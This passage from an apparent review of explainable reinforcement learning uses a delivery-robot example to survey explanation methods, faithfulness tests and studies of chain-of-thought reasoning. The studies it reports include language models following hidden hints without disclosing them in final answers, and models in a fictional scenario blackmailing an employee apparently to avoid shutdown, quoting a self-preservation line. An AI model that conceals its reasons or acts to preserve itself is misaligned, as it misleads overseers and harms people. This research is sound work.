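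Across 100 recorded episodes in each task, the method needed only slightly more changes when it estimated the probabilities from data than when it knew them exactly. Gumbel-max often gave a smaller number, especially in one of the grids and in an aircraft task. Lally and colleagues regard these smaller numbers as underestimates, which they are if the improvement has to be certain under every model. If the Gumbel-max model were true, however, the smaller number would be right, and the cautious method's results would include unnecessary changes.

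For the robot's crash on the long route, the cautious method would find no other route that reliably delivers the parcel, because the short route also fails in the worst case. The engineer would then have to go back to the log to find out what the robot hit.

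## Putting the explanation into words

An engineer can work from logs and probabilities, but the customer at the door needs a sentence. At the fork, the long route halves the chance of a crash, from 0.2 to 0.1, and takes three steps instead of one. In points of reward, the safer trip gains 4 and the extra time costs 2. A program could turn these numbers into any of the following:

- Accurate: "I took the long route because I crash there on one trip in ten, compared with two in ten on the short route. It takes two more steps, but my designers count a crash as far worse than a delay."
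- Too vague to be useful: "I took the long route because it offers the best balance of safety and speed."
- Fluent but false: "The short route would have ended in a crash, so I took the long one to make sure your parcel arrived safely."

The vague sentence would fit almost any choice. If each step carried a penalty of 3, the robot would take the short route, and the program could use the same sentence with one word changed. The false sentence presents a two-in-ten chance as a certainty and describes the long route as safer than it is. It is also the most reassuring of the three, so a customer who can't see the numbers may like it best.

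### Templates and set questions

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks, such as "I took the ___ route because it lowers the chance of a crash from ___ to ___." A program fills the blanks with computed values, so it can't add details that nobody measured, such as a wet floor. The fixed words can still mislead. Khan and colleagues, for example, used "as high as any other action" both when actions tied and when they differed nearly twofold. Whoever writes the template also has to foresee every kind of reason. With a step penalty of 3, the agent takes the short route, and the template above would wrongly read that this "lowers" the chance of a crash from 0.1 to 0.2.

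*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions using a learned model of the robot's own behaviour. It is meant to help people who work alongside robots, who may learn little from the control code even when they can read it. The system works for hand-written rules and for policies learned by reinforcement learning, whether they are stored in a table or a neural network.

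Suppose a co-worker asks when the delivery robot takes the long route. A program could collect the recorded states in which it did so, describe them with true-or-false statements such as "the floor is wet", and look for a short combination of statements that distinguishes those states from the others. The answer might be "I take the long route when the floor is wet." If the co-worker asks why the robot didn't take the short route today, the program could report which of those statements would have to change.

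These answers describe when the robot does something, but not what it gains by doing it. They still help people find faults, and Hayes and Shah report that non-experts could do this with their system. A co-worker who hears "I take the long route when the lights are off" knows something is wrong. But the program can give that answer only if somebody thought to include a statement about the lights.

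### Reasons a person might have given

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to explain a move as a human player would. People played the arcade game Frogger, which paused for ten seconds after each action so that they could say aloud why they had taken it. The researchers then trained a neural network on these explanations to produce similar ones from the state of the game and the latest action. For a move to the left, one version of the network produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

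Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences *rationales* and state that they need not reveal how the agent made its decision. The network doesn't receive the agent's action values as input. It learns what people tend to say when a frog moves left in a certain position, so it would produce the same sentence for an agent that had moved left by chance.

One version of the network received only a small window around the frog, which was enough for an agent to learn to play well. Another version received the whole board, and its rationale for the same leftward move was that the logs higher up would arrive too late. If the agent receives only the window, such a rationale may refer to something the agent never observed. Yet people preferred the more detailed rationales when trying to understand the agent's behaviour.

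A rationale can be a quick and pleasant way to tell a bystander what a robot seems to be doing. It is a poor guide for an engineer, because a network trained on human couriers' explanations could attribute the long route to a slippery floor even if the robot has no sensor for water.

### From a question to a tool and back

*TalkToAgent* uses a language model to interpret the user's question and to word the answer, while ordinary programs do most of the calculation in between. It divides the work among five instances of a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

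- The coordinator picks an explanation tool and fills in its settings, such as a time and an action.
- The coder writes any new program the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether that program does what the user asked.
- The debugger reads error messages and advises the coder.
- The explainer receives the question, the tool's graphs and a description of the system, and writes a short answer.

The demonstration uses the system of four water tanks, in which an agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one can disturb the other. Besides asking which inputs influenced the agent, a user can ask four kinds of question about its behaviour.

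| Question about | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Splits the future reward by type and by time | What is the agent trying to achieve in the long run? |
| Another action | Holds the action for a chosen period | What if the pumps stayed at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds? |
| Another manner | Smooths, exaggerates or reverses the agent's actions | Why not act more conservatively? |
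| Another policy | Writes a new controller and runs it | Why not use an on-off controller? |

To act on a word like "conservative", the coordinator translates it into a number, α, and the program changes the voltages by the rule

new voltage now = last new voltage + α × (original voltage now − last new voltage)

Suppose the agent raised a pump from 5 to 7 volts and kept it there. With α = 0.3, the new voltage rises gradually, to 5.6, 6.02 and then 6.31. This is a smoothed copy of what the agent did, and an agent trained to be cautious might act differently. An α above 1 exaggerates the change.

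When the user asks about another policy, the coder has to write code. In one example, the user asks for a controller that switches each pump between 1 and 8 volts depending on whether the water is above or below its target. The program runs this controller for 200 seconds, returns control to the agent and compares the two runs. The explainer's answer was that the on-off controller made the levels less stable and earned less reward.

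### What the accuracy figures cover

The paper tests the coordinator on 90 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt included worked examples and 96.6% of the time without them. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, chose correctly 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could reasonably handle. GPT-4.1 also filled in the settings correctly every time.

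Writing new controllers was harder. The coder had up to ten attempts at each of ten requests, and without the debugger it often repeated the same error until it had no attempts left. The debugger greatly reduced these failures. Some programs ran without an error but did the wrong thing, such as not keeping a pump at its maximum as the user had asked. The evaluator caught such cases, but it is also a language model, so it can miss some.

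None of these figures measures whether the final answers are true. The paper assesses that by discussing a few examples, one of which shows why a count of correct answers would have been useful. The user asks whether reversing the agent's actions would prevent the level in one tank from briefly moving the wrong way. According to the paper's discussion, the reversal immediately eased this problem but made it worse in the other tank. In the answer printed in the supplement, however, GPT-4.1 wrote that the reversal amplified the problem and worsened control both immediately and in the long run. Both versions advise against the reversal, but they disagree about whether it eased the problem the user asked about.

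A language model can describe a wrong result clearly. According to the supplement, the researchers corrected an error in the tool that ranks the agent's inputs, which slightly changed its results. The original answer had read just as smoothly. At the fork, the simulation in *TalkToAgent* would leave out the crashes, so a language model could accurately describe how the robot had wasted two steps and still miss the crashes.

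### Giving the language model something to go on

Other systems differ mainly in the evidence they give the language model. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a decision tree to imitate the agent and gives the language model only the branch that leads to the current action. In one test, a simulated rescue engineer heads east, which could mean it is exploring or going to clear rubble. A branch that checks only for unexplored rooms suggests it is exploring.

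Across 20 ambiguous cases of this kind, half with an exploring engineer and half with an exploring medic, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when it had the branch. It got none right when it had examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no evidence of its behaviour. But for a rescuing agent with a short-term goal, it predicted the next action correctly in only 40% of cases from the branch, compared with 75% from the examples. The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so that the researchers would know their true intentions, and a tree can probably imitate such rules more easily than it can imitate a neural network. When the tree is wrong about an agent, the language model's explanation will describe the tree's behaviour instead of the agent's.

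*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarises a whole policy. Its program turns 50 episodes into text and prompts GPT-4-turbo to describe the patterns. It generates ten summaries and picks one that is fairly typical of them, which removes unusual mistakes but keeps any that the model makes every time. For an agent that unlocks doors, the summary gave a typical episode length of 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured average of 20.25. Six experts also wrote summaries, which agreed substantially with the program's.

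*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations correctly predict what an agent will do. The study trained three agents to play the survival game Crafter: one that sought diamonds, one that hoarded items and one that avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of the form "if the state changed in this way, the agent would do that". A program then checked each prediction by changing the state and running the agent.

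| How the language model wrote the explanation | Predictions correct | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.99 |
| With tools, then reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools, then testing each claim on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The last row is the paper's own method, FAX, which splits a draft into separate claims and looks for a test that could prove each uncertain claim wrong. If a draft claims that the delivery robot avoided a wet corridor, the program could remove the water from the robot's input and run the policy again. If the robot still takes the longer route, the claim must be removed. Merely asking the language model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, because the model had no new information about the agent.

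The improvement is large, but more than half of the predictions still failed. An explanation that makes only a few simple claims gets easier tests, which can affect its score. FAX may also have an advantage because its checks and the final tests both work by editing the state. The same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations and the predictions, and no people took part. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without the checks.

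### Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents are themselves language models. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The model reads this text as it continues, so the stated reasons could produce the action. They could also, like the rationales for Frogger, sound right but play no part in the choice.

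A common test is to slip a hint into a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried this on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the text changed the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

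The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The table also shows the results of a rougher search for words related to the hint.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (judge) | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
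| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models, ERNIE-4.5-21B, Nemotron-Nano-9B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored between 56.3% and 62.8% with the judge. Models admitted using a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but admitted following an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5% of the time.

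The rates depend heavily on the method. A different automatic classifier put Qwen3.5-27B at 98.9% instead of 68.3%. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps partly because its hints were less explicit. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is harder to dismiss. Young interprets it as models suppressing what they know, though a short answer may omit the hint just because it omits most things. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

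### When the reasons don't support the decision

Poker is a closer parallel to the robot's choice, because a player can compare the chance of winning with the price of staying in the hand. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models write down both numbers, a rule for using them and a decision, and then act.

The models' actions nearly always matched their stated decisions. The two conflicted in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A cruder program that inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning put the rate at 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, mostly because it picked out options that the model had considered and rejected.

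The decision followed less reliably from the stated reasons. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. Its own rule was to raise when the difference exceeded 5 points, but it only called because it considered the hand "marginal". Such misapplied rules accounted for a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Haiku's 218 cases, 99.5% were too cautious, a pattern that random arithmetic errors would not explain. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

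A language-model robot with the same habit might write that the long route is worth 3 and the short route 1, and that it takes the route with the higher value, but then go the short way because three steps seem like a lot. Someone who checked only whether the robot did what it announced would find nothing wrong.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent this kind of mismatch by optimising a language agent's decisions and explanations together. In the paper's surveys, the agent's explanations contained almost no invented facts, while the rate of invented facts for ordinary chain-of-thought explanations was 81.7% in one setting. But an explanation without invented facts can still leave out the factor that determined the decision.

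### Replacing one step of the reasoning

To find out whether a stated reason affects the result, researchers can remove it and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this by *resampling*. They stop the model just before a sentence, let it write a new sentence and finish, and repeat this 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning and compare the final answers with those from runs that contain the original sentence:

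importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions move further apart. Suppose a language-model robot writes "the short corridor looks wet" and then takes the long route in 90% of runs. If it still takes the long route in 85% of runs when that sentence is removed, the importance is about 0.01. If it does so in only 20%, the importance is about 1.4, and the wet corridor is a reason worth reporting.

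They tested DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest, but it doesn't account for earlier plans that may already have made the calculations inevitable. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also relies on immediate answers. It slightly alters the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if the answer hardly changes. Resampling might still show that such a step is important.

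A model may also repeat an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample until the idea no longer returns. They tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama-based Nemotron Ultra model in a fictional scenario where models threaten to expose an employee's affair, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail.

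Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation does not seem to drive the blackmail in a meaningful way. The evidence supports the narrower claim that writing the sentence about self-preservation makes little difference. The motive could still act through the plan even if the model never states it.

They also looked at reasons that the model leaves out. They took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave longer and longer portions of it to the same model without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as the portions grew, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as whether to go back and check. Highlighting one sentence as "the reason" would therefore misdescribe these cases, because the hint's influence was spread across the text.

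*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar split for agents that move through grids described in text. When researchers inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the agents' actions followed that reasoning. But changes in the agents' reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard for models that control cars and robots, requiring that the stated reasoning help cause the action. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a car's reasoning, the steering should change to match. Because this is hard to guarantee, the paper uses a weaker measure to train models, one that needs only the reasoning and actions already recorded.

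Resampling comes closer to the strict standard but takes a lot of computation. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence 100 times would take more than 14,000 runs for a single answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for needing this much computation and instead fits a structural causal model to the effects of changing parts of the text. A delivery robot couldn't run thousands of trials while a customer waits, but an engineer could test its most common reasons before deployment.

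## Checking that the explanation is true of the agent

An engineer can test a robot's explanations before any customer reads them. Each test catches different faults, so an explanation that passes one may fail another. The forecasts are the easiest to test first, because the engineer doesn't need to know how the robot works inside.

### Comparing forecasts with real trips

Suppose an explanation gives the robot a 0.9 chance of arriving by the long route. The engineer sends the robot that way 200 times, and it arrives 160 times. If the forecast were right, the share of arrivals would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 0.021. The observed share of 0.8 is nearly five standard errors too low, so the forecast is wrong. With only 20 trips, 16 arrivals would have been weak evidence against the forecast, because even if it were correct, there would be 16 or fewer arrivals about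 13% of the time.

A single crash is even weaker evidence that the robot's forecast was wrong. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts an agent's runs into four groups, according to whether the agent expected to succeed and whether it did, and treats confident failures as the most serious. This is a good way to find runs worth examining, but one long trip in ten would land in that group even if the robot's forecast probabilities were exactly right.

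Most agents rarely meet the same state 200 times, so the engineer has to pool forecasts from different states. Of all the runs with a forecast near 0.8, for example, about 80% should succeed. Forecasts that pass this test at every level are *calibrated*. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents to predict real-world events, sorts forecasts into ten such groups. It also scores each forecast by its Brier loss:

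loss = (p − z)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless as an explanation. If the robot takes two routes equally often and arrives on 90% of trips by one and 80% by the other, a forecast of 0.85 for every trip is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to prefer either route. Its average Brier loss is 0.1275, barely worse than the 0.125 for the correct forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8. The engineer should therefore check the forecasts for each route separately.

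Checking the explanation is harder for the rejected route, because a robot that always goes the long way leaves no record of the short one. Someone has to make it take the short route, in the building or in a simulator. This is worth doing because estimates of an action's value can be wrong. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) compared a network's estimates of action values for a ventilation system with simulations of the candidate actions in ten states. The network had picked the best action in only five. It was still good enough to train the agent, but an explanation that used it to compare actions would often have justified the wrong one.

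The researchers replaced the network's estimates with direct simulation and gave every candidate action the same future disturbances. Using the same disturbances for both routes would also help at the fork. If the long route succeeds whenever the short route does under the same disturbances, the standard deviation of the difference in reward falls from 20 to 12, and the engineer needs about 144 pairs of trips instead of 400.

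### Adding up the parts

A forecast can be accurate without being the agent's reason for acting. The blackjack agent stopped drawing cards because it overestimated its chance of going over 21, so an explanation that gave the correct chance would have misstated why it stopped. The engineer therefore also has to compare the explanation with the value the agent acts on.

If the explanation splits the value the agent gives an action into parts, the parts should add up to that value. If they don't, they may be predictions of different futures. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in an older way of splitting rewards.

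Forecasts for successive time steps should also add up after discounting, except for rewards that come after the last step. Ruggeri and colleagues give a limit on that remainder. The forecasts can explain a choice only if the remainder is small compared with the gap between the two actions. The long route leads by 2 points, so if the forecasts for each action might leave out more than 1 point, the missing rewards could reverse the order.

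*xSRL* (2024) applies a similar check to agents that learn one value for danger and another for the task. It measures how far the values in the explanation are from the agent's own. How accurately the explanations described danger depended heavily on how the agent had learned to be safe. They were less accurate for one agent that had learned from expert demonstrations, which may not have covered every risky situation.

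Errors that cancel out will pass this check. An arrival part of 10, a crash part of −4 and a time part of −3 add up to the long route's value of 3, but they imply that the robot always arrives yet crashes on 13% of its trips. Comparing each part with real trips would reveal the mistake.

### Changing the reason

The engineer can also remove whatever an explanation cites as the reason and see whether the choice changes. FAX, which Kim and colleagues built to check a language model's explanations, rejects a claim if the choice stays the same. For example, one draft explanation was that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. To test this, FAX can remove everything related to iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It runs up to three tests per claim and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. In 34 of 41 scenarios, this testing scored higher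 than just asking the language model to reconsider the same drafts.

The rule can be too strict. Suppose the short corridor is both wet and dark, and either would be enough to send the robot the long way. Removing only the water wouldn't change the robot's route, so the program would mark the water as refuted. It would do the same for the darkness, even though both are real reasons. To find this out, the engineer has to remove both and then put them back one at a time.

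Many researchers measure the agent's performance instead of its choice. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent does much worse. Removing everything else should make little difference. This is a reasonable test of what the agent needs in general, but it can mislead about a single decision. If the engineer blanks out the door numbers, the robot may get lost and lose reward, even though the door numbers had nothing to do with its choice at the fork. An edited image may also be unlike anything the agent saw in training, which makes any change in behaviour hard to interpret.

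*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests of this kind by the comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. Tests that differ in these respects can rank the same explanations differently, so a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another means little without the name of the test.

### Unfamiliar states and retrained agents

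An explanation of a robot's actions may pass every test in the building where the robot learned but fail in another building. It may also be correct about one trained robot and wrong about another that behaves identically.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrated both problems with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural network policies on the same expert decisions, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. They then worked out every state that each policy could reach, and found that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. But the ranking of the state's features differed among many of those 82, so a perception explanation for one could be false of another.

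The differences were modest in the examples the paper lists. Those 21 policies had nine different feature rankings, but the top four features were always the taxi's two coordinates, its fuel and a marker for whether the task was over.

The researchers then gave five of the identical policies more jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. With nine, none finished. A forecast of each policy's behaviour in the original task would have been correct and the same for all five, but it would not have predicted these results. Behaviour explanations are more likely than perception explanations to remain true when someone retrains the agent, but only in the situations where the engineer has tested them.

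These policies learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward, so the numbers may differ for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Either way, the engineer should repeat the tests with wet floors, blocked corridors and new doors, and again whenever someone retrains the robot. If a separate trained model produces the explanation, the engineer should also retrain that model with several seeds.

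### Where the errors come from

When an explanation fails, the cause is often one of a few common faults.

**Overestimated values.** Many agents learn by Q-learning, which Saulières gives as

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The "max" picks the highest estimate in the next state, which is often too high. Suppose the robot's estimates for the two routes are each off by 2 points, up or down with equal chance. The long route then looks worth 5 or 1, and the short one 3 or −1. The higher of the two estimates is 3.5 on average, although the better route is worth only 3. This adds half a point to the estimated value of the state before the fork, and to any explanation based on that value. The parts of an explanation can add up exactly and still be too optimistic, so the engineer also needs to check them against real trips.

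Ruggeri and colleagues found that their event forecasts were mostly too low, because the estimates start at zero and each one is learned from the estimate for a shorter horizon. They assigned the remaining probability to the episode having already ended, so that estimate was too high.

A learned simulator predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors build up. If each step is right 95% of the time and mistakes are never corrected, only 36% of 20-step runs are right throughout. Real simulators can degrade much faster. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predictions had already deteriorated substantially after one or two steps, so the researchers simulated only one step at a time. A simulator tested only on single steps from recorded states may therefore be useless for explaining an action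 by its distant results.

A surrogate model, such as a decision tree trained to imitate an agent, can match every recorded action for the wrong reason. If a robot responds to darkness, but the wet corridor was also dark on every recorded trip, a tree that checks for water will predict the same actions. On a trip past a dry, dark corridor, the tree's prediction and the robot's action would differ. Milani and colleagues point out that such an explanation describes the approximation, not the original policy.

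Some policies choose partly at random. If a robot takes the long route 70% of the time, the only explanation for why it took the short route today is that it does so on three trips in ten. A program that looks for a further reason will probably still find one, such as the two steps the short route saves. Randomness can also make a single comparison misleading. If the engineer runs this robot once with the water and once without, its choice will differ 42% of the time even if it ignores water, so the engineer has to compare how often it takes each route over many runs.

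### Whether the agent expected anything

An explanation can pass all these tests and still contain a questionable word. "It took the long route because it expected to arrive safely" seems to say that the robot predicted a safe arrival. The robot at the fork has only two stored numbers, 3 and 1, which are estimates of future reward. "It expected more reward" is therefore true in a limited sense, but nothing in the robot represents arriving or crashing. The agents that Towers and colleagues retrained are an intermediate case. They choose by adding up forecasts of when rewards will come, so they literally act on expectations about rewards, though not about the events that bring them.

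The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose the designer lowers the crash penalty from 30 to 5 without retraining the robot. A robot that stores the chances of each outcome could recalculate and switch to the short route at once. The robot with two stored numbers would keep taking the long route. It acts from habit, because its training reflected the consequences of its actions but it doesn't work them out when it chooses.

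Reinforcement learning without a model of the environment is often said to produce habits of this kind. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls it a prime example of adaptive behaviour in a system that merely reacts, and notes that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason with an internal model. This is an argument about the method rather than an experiment on a trained network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) mentions reports that some agents trained this way develop something like an internal map.

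Behaviour alone can't establish how a particular agent chooses its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering a predictive model from the choices of any agent that performs close enough to the best possible level. The procedure can fail for an agent that has learned how its world works but plans badly. Even when it succeeds, it doesn't establish that the agent uses such a model to choose its actions. Establishing that requires examining the agent's internal workings.

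### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone, without a model of the game. Its network's internal activity is laid out like the board, with a patch for each square.

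The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict, from each patch, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Classifiers that used the agent's activity did far better than classifiers that used only the board. The predictions for all the squares together formed a route from each box to a target. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving.

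A classifier can detect information that the agent never uses, so the researchers also changed the routes represented in the agent's network. They built puzzles with a short path and a long path, where the agent normally took the short one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle using the long path. They tested this in each of the network's three layers, on 200 puzzles about the agent's own path and 200 about the path of a box.

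| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored routes affect what the agent does, but weaker evidence that the agent compares routes by their consequences. The researchers infer the comparison from examples in which the agent starts with an appealing route, apparently finds that it is blocked, and replaces it. In other examples, a wall appears or disappears during play and the agent changes its plan without retraining, which a habit would not explain. The researchers also designed the test puzzles by hand and repeated the "never" pattern at every step, which may have discouraged the agent from entering those squares whatever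 its plan was.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. They found the plan directly in the network, without trained classifiers. Of the network's 96 channels (layers of activity covering the whole board), 59 held the planned paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing the memory in those 59 channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% when the memory was erased in 37 randomly chosen path channels.

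The network builds a path by extending it one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases its last few steps so that another path can take over. The connections that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so the agent has learned part of a model of the game without being given one. When the researchers strengthened those connections by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kind of connections in four more networks trained from different seeds.

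For these agents, "it pushed the box down because it planned to push it right afterwards" can be literally true. It is unclear how far this extends, because planning helps in Sokoban and this type of network is unusually well suited to it. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and, in early results, in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary task would learn to plan. Until someone has looked inside the delivery robot, it is safer to say "The robot has learned to prefer the long route, and by that route it arrives nine times in ten," because both parts can be checked and neither attributes a prediction to the robot.

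### How rarely anyone compares methods

Only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey compare the quality of one method's explanations with another's, so an engineer choosing between reward decomposition and a causal graph will rarely find a study that tried both on the same agent.

Shared tests exist mainly for perception explanations. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark that measures the fidelity, stability and computing time of methods that rank features, and an earlier procedure that tests saliency maps by altering the image. A set of general measures from 2021 covers how simple and stable an explanation is, and how much performance is lost when a readable model replaces the agent. None of these checks whether a forecast is accurate, for example whether a forecast of 0.9 should have been 0.8.

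Kim and colleagues have since introduced CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, the survival-game test they used for FAX, which comes closer to the kind of test that behaviour explanations need. Its 41 scenarios cover questions about why the agent acted as it did (10), what it would do if something were different (11), what would change its decision (10), and its future plan (10). FAX did best on the "why" questions, where 54% of its explanations' predictions were correct, and worst on the questions about what would change the decision, where 35% were correct.

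The researchers chose agents with unusual goals because behaviour on ordinary tasks is too easy to guess. On three familiar data sets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. FAX, which could query the classifier, scored 0.70. After the researchers removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers, the language model scored 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text, while FAX scored 0.71. The language model's high first score had come largely from knowing what a sensible classifier would do. An explanation of the delivery robot could pass a weak test in the same way, since most people would guess that a robot avoids wet floors.

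Because each explanation supplies its own tests, Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states. A more serious weakness for explanations based on outcomes is that the benchmark tests only predictions of the agent's next action after a change to the state. An explanation could score perfectly and still be wrong about everything that follows the action, such as whether the agent survives.

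Ruggeri and colleagues checked outcomes against exact probabilities, which requires a small task where the chance of every event is known. In a real building, the engineer still has to count how often the robot arrives.

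## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe an agent accurately and still not help people, who may misread or ignore it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to show it to people and test what they can do afterwards. They seldom do this. Saulières counted user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and Milani and colleagues had earlier found them in 16 of 74.

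### What a study can measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that studies should measure what people do with an explanation, and not only what they think of it. For the delivery robot, a researcher could set any of these tasks:

- **Predict the next action.** People see a new fork and say which way the robot will go. The answers are easy to score, but some actions are easy to guess, and the explanation can't mention the action in question.
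- **Identify priorities or goals.** People say whether the robot cares more about crashes or delays. The researcher needs several agents trained on different rewards, so that the right answers are known and vary.
- **Choose the better agent.** People compare two robots and pick one. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* cites a study in which people did this better after seeing where two agents disagreed than after seeing a separate summary of each.
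- **Find a fault.** People decide whether the robot is behaving as it should, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

Many studies also have people rate their satisfaction and their trust in the agent. These ratings can rise even when understanding doesn't, because a false explanation can be more reassuring than an accurate one. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanations, warns that relying too heavily on human judgement can reward persuasiveness, since people tend to favour simple explanations.

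Higher trust isn't always desirable. The robot crashes on one trip in ten, so a customer who comes to trust it with a priceless vase is mistaken. A good explanation of a faulty robot should lower trust. Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings, partly to check whether confident people are right. Someone with a firm but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

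### Predicting what the agent will do

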